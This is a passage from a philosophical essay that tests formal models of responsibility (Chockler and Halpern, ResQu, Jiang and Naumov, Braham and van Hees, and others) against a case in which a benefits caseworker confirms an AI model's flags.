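In the benefits case, payments stop only if the model flags a claim and the caseworker confirms the flag. Each contribution was decisive, so each scores 1. Suppose instead that either the model's flag or the caseworker's decision was enough to stop the payments, and both occurred. Each would have been decisive only if the other had not occurred, so each scores 1/2.

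These scores are not shares of a whole. The six winning voters' scores add up to 6, and the 11 unanimous voters' scores add up to nearly 2. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

They also suggest weighting contributions that differ in size. In their example, a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100 pounds. They say that the porch could bear 999 pounds and that each person scores 1/2, but this is a slip, because such a porch collapses only under both loads and each person should score 1. If it could bear only 50 pounds, either load would have been enough, and weighting by pounds would give 9/10 and 1/10. Those figures do add up to 1, because pounds can be added, but there is no common unit for comparing the ministry's threshold with a six-minute review.

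The scores also depend on what the person calculating them treats as possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. If the first could split his votes evenly, the second would break the tie, so her score is 1/2. If he has to cast them as a block, her vote can never matter and her score is 0. Similarly, where either the model or the caseworker can stop payments, the caseworker scores 1/2 only if the person calculating accepts that the model might not have flagged the claimant. An engineer who insists that the model always flags such files would give him 0.

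Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man who fires the bullet is responsible to degree 1 and the others to degree 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the caseworker believed that 5% of flags were wrong, his blame for wrongly stopping a payment would be 0.05. If his training should have taught him that 30% of flags on irregular earnings were wrong, his blame would be 0.3. The formula works with either figure, so it doesn't determine whether he was negligent. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they think moral judgments need both.

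### The human share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that 1/(k + 1) describes a single past event in which everyone's actions are known. Someone designing a system needs an average over many future decisions. They therefore measure how uncertain the outcome remains once all the machine's information is known, and divide this by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

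human share = H(outcome, given the machine's information) / H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose the model flags half of all files, and the caseworker follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it has flagged the file. Before seeing the model's output, an observer would give even odds on whether payments stop, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing the output reduces this to about 0.47 bits, because the observer can then predict the decision with 90% accuracy. The human share is therefore 0.47. If the caseworker always followed the model, the share would be 0.

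Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has her own information and makes the final decision. They find that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions. Their formula does not distinguish between a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless the operator stops it, because it depends only on which objects the weapon attacks. They conclude that promises to keep a human in the loop are misleading. Their analysis assumes that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is and wants the same results as its designers, and that conditions do not change.

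But a large share does not indicate good oversight. A caseworker who tossed a coin for every file would have a share of 1. One who checked every file carefully and found the model always right would have a share of 0, as would one who confirmed every flag without opening a file. The measure can divide the whole decision between human and machine only by crediting the machine with everything on which they agree.

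The result also depends on which decisions are counted. Suppose the model flags one claim in ten, and the caseworker confirms 90% of the flags and never sees the other claims. If the flag is the only information he gets from the model, his share over all claims is about 0.11. Over the flagged claims alone, his share is 1, because the model's output is the same for each of them and all the variation in outcomes comes from him. In a legal dispute, the caseworker's lawyer would therefore want to count all claims, and the ministry's lawyer only the flagged ones.

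### Who could have prevented it alone

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) do not assign degrees of responsibility. They define a person as responsible for a harm if that person could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody could have taken such an action, and "diffusion" if several people could have. They consider diffusion a fault because each person can blame the others.

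Their test and the earlier scores can be compared for a case in which the model and the caseworker both say "stop", neither knowing the other's answer:

| Rule | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Who could have prevented it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stop only if both say so | 1 each | Either of them, so there is diffusion |
| Payments stop if at least one says so | 1/2 each | Neither of them, so there is a gap |

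The definition covers control but not fault, as one of Jiang and Naumov's own examples shows. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind and broke his neck. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have prevented it once the uncle braked. By this test, the uncle is responsible for his injury even though he was trying to obey the law, and the lorry driver is not responsible at all. To judge fault, an individualist would at least ask how closely the lorry had been following.

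Under this test, the caseworker is also responsible, whether or not he could have known that the flag was wrong, because he could have saved the claimant's income by rejecting it.

Having people decide in a fixed order, each knowing the earlier choices, can close some gaps in responsibility, but not all. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board supports it and the governor then grants it. If the board refuses, the governor can't save the prisoner. The board couldn't have saved him on its own either, because the governor might have refused. If he turns out to have been innocent, nobody is responsible for his execution under this definition. That is hard to accept, since the board could have given him a chance.

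### Why a tidy rule needs a dictator

A 2018 result by Braham and van Hees, which Jiang and Naumov summarise, seems to show that no shared decision can avoid such problems. It concerns panels whose members all judge at the same time and by criteria fixed in advance, like the three assessors who judged the claimant's form. A member of such a panel can rarely guarantee a result, so Braham and van Hees use a weaker test. Roughly, someone is responsible for an outcome if they did not take the most effective step available to prevent it.

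They then require the panel's rule to leave no gaps in responsibility and to avoid fragmenting it, which would make different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome. They prove that only a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision, meets both requirements.

The second demand is easy to give up, so the proof is no argument for dictators. If one official is responsible for the finding that the form understated the claimant's income, and another for the finding that she knew it did, the claimant can question each official about his own finding. Many organisations divide work this way on purpose. An individualist who accepts fragmentation can still hold a person responsible for each part of the verdict, though perhaps nobody for the whole.

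The result also doesn't cover panels whose members decide in turn. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team that has to send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If Ann, the only woman, chooses her costume last, she can always match one of the two men, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch. This rule has neither a gap nor diffusion, and all three dancers have a real choice. But it works by giving the last person enough power to prevent a bad outcome. Checking whether a rule has these properties is also hard for large groups, since Jiang and Naumov show that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

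### Responsible for nobody being responsible

In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who could have prevented the responsibility gap itself. If the clemency board had supported the prisoner, the governor could have saved him and would have been responsible for refusing. The board is "second-order" responsible because it brought about a situation in which nobody was responsible. Their everyday example is a conference submission that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the gap.

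The same step can be repeated. Someone may be responsible for the fact that nobody was responsible for the gap, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, this search finds at least one responsible person within n steps, provided the harm was avoidable. This is the best formal result individualists have. If nobody at the ministry had to check how the model treats irregular earnings, the search leads to the official who could have given someone that task.

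However, Jiang and Naumov's method may find that the responsible party is the model. They think an artificial agent's responsibility should for now probably pass to its owners and manufacturers, but that only moves the problem of many hands to the supplier. The method can also excuse people too easily. Suppose three factories each have enough waste to kill all the fish in a river. The first holds its waste back, the second dumps its waste, and the third then does the same. On a group account, the second and third are responsible together, because they could have agreed to stop. Jiang and Naumov prefer their own answer because it holds only the second factory responsible. But the third also dumped a lethal dose, and its only defence is that the fish would have died anyway, an excuse Thompson rejected when officials used it.

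### More influence, less of a trace

These models assume that each person makes one clear choice. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, examine what happens when a person and a program go back and forth. They treat the person as an "oracle", the term in the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can consult, and describe three arrangements using a route planner:

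- **Trivial monitoring.** The driver can accept or ignore the one route the program suggests, but cannot otherwise change the result.
- **Endpoint action.** The program offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver makes the final choice.
- **Involved interaction.** The driver says she wants to visit a relative, the program asks when and with whom, and her answers shape its next questions. It may end up suggesting the train.

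The caseworker, who can only let a flag through or block it, is a trivial monitor. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings, and ideally involved interaction, because a person who takes part throughout can notice mistakes earlier. But they think involved interaction makes it much harder to find out afterwards who caused a failure, because the questions and answers influence each other.

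They call this an unavoidable trade-off between legal responsibility and explainability, but in their account involved interaction makes both worse. If nobody can explain what the person contributed, nobody can say how far she is responsible. Her influence over the result improves, so their argument points to a trade-off between that influence and the other two.

They also don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. They equate predicting what a system will do with explaining what it did, but a chess game that nobody could have predicted is easy to replay from a record of the moves. The program in their model is deterministic, so an investigator with a complete log could rerun it with one of the caseworker's answers changed. The investigator would still have to guess how the caseworker would have answered the new questions that followed, so some of the difficulty would remain.

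### A claimed proof that shares run out

The boldest claim comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April. They argue that when AI systems are autonomous enough and influence people who influence them in turn, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
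- Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that person did and knew.
- At least one share is larger than some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The contradiction appears when the shares of responsibility are added up. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI system's autonomy from 0 to 1, according to how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if the least autonomous system in a loop scores 0.7, no member of the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 0.3. In a loop of one trader and two trading programs, each can then bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Their shares total at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. In any loop of three, some responsibility is left unassigned whenever the lowest autonomy score is above 2/3.

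The conflict comes mostly from the second condition, the cap on shares, which is implausible. Suppose a man fires a gun into a dark house, knowing there is a one in ten chance of hitting the woman asleep inside, and kills her. Under the cap, he can bear at most a tenth of the responsibility for her death. Nobody else was involved, so the other nine-tenths belong to no one. The conditions therefore conflict even in a case with one person, no AI and no loop. The low probability might make him less blameworthy than a man who was sure to kill, but it doesn't make anyone else responsible for the rest.

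Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that the conditions can always be met below their threshold. Their proof assumes that everyone's probabilities add up to at least 1. They take this assumption from the legal test of causation that Porter and colleagues also use, but that test places no such limit on anyone's foresight, and the man with the gun is a counterexample.

They support the demand that shares add up to 1 partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several wrongdoers pay for the whole loss. But if two defendants are each liable for the whole loss, their liabilities add up to 2.

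The proof also gives no share to anyone outside the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that an outsider's action doesn't change the equations that describe how the members respond to each other, but it can still change the inputs to those equations. A manager who sets the daily target changes what the caseworker does, even if she never touches the model. The proof therefore excludes the sort of person an individualist would investigate first. Yet it allows the two trading programs to hold shares, which most philosophers would deny they can do.

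Even if the proof were sound, it would not apply to the caseworker. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt systems in which information goes only from the AI to a human reviewer, and they think this exemption covers most of the uses that the AI Act regulates. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems show that the program agrees with their formulas, but they acknowledge that this is not evidence about real organisations. They also say that the impossibility disappears on a relational view, under which it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. This does not seem to follow, because the cap on each person's share would remain.

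### Money has to add up

Compensation does have a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's $100 bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But if Billy has no money, joint and several liability lets Ned recover the full $100 from Suzy before the loss is divided between the children.

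British courts faced a harder version of this problem when workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several workplaces. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure owed 30% of the damages. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat failures of human oversight in a similar way. But within months Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma, and victims could again recover full damages from any one responsible employer. Years of exposure are also much easier to measure than the effects of a confusing screen or a daily target.

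Blame has no fixed total to divide among the parties. If a second caseworker had carelessly confirmed the same flag, the first would have been no less careless. Floridi's rule that each contributor is fully responsible is therefore at least coherent, and so is Lewis's view that several people involved in one burglary each commit a wrong of their own. An individualist doesn't need shares of blame that add up to 1, so proving that no such shares exist doesn't show that a group is guilty.

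These results show that a ministry can't have a panel that judges simultaneously, leaves no gaps, never fragments responsibility and has no dictator, at least on Braham and van Hees's definition of responsibility. The proofs assume definitions like this one and can't show that they are right. The verdict on the clemency board depends on the moral question of whether responsibility requires the power to prevent a harm single-handedly or only the power to make it less likely.

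The calculations also cannot explain the remainder that Thompson conceded, where small mistakes by many people cost thousands of others their income. Part of that loss may be bad luck, and part may be the fault of a ministry that kept using a process it knew to be unreliable. To tell the two apart, an inquiry would have to find out what the ministry knew and whether its procedures allowed it to act on that knowledge.
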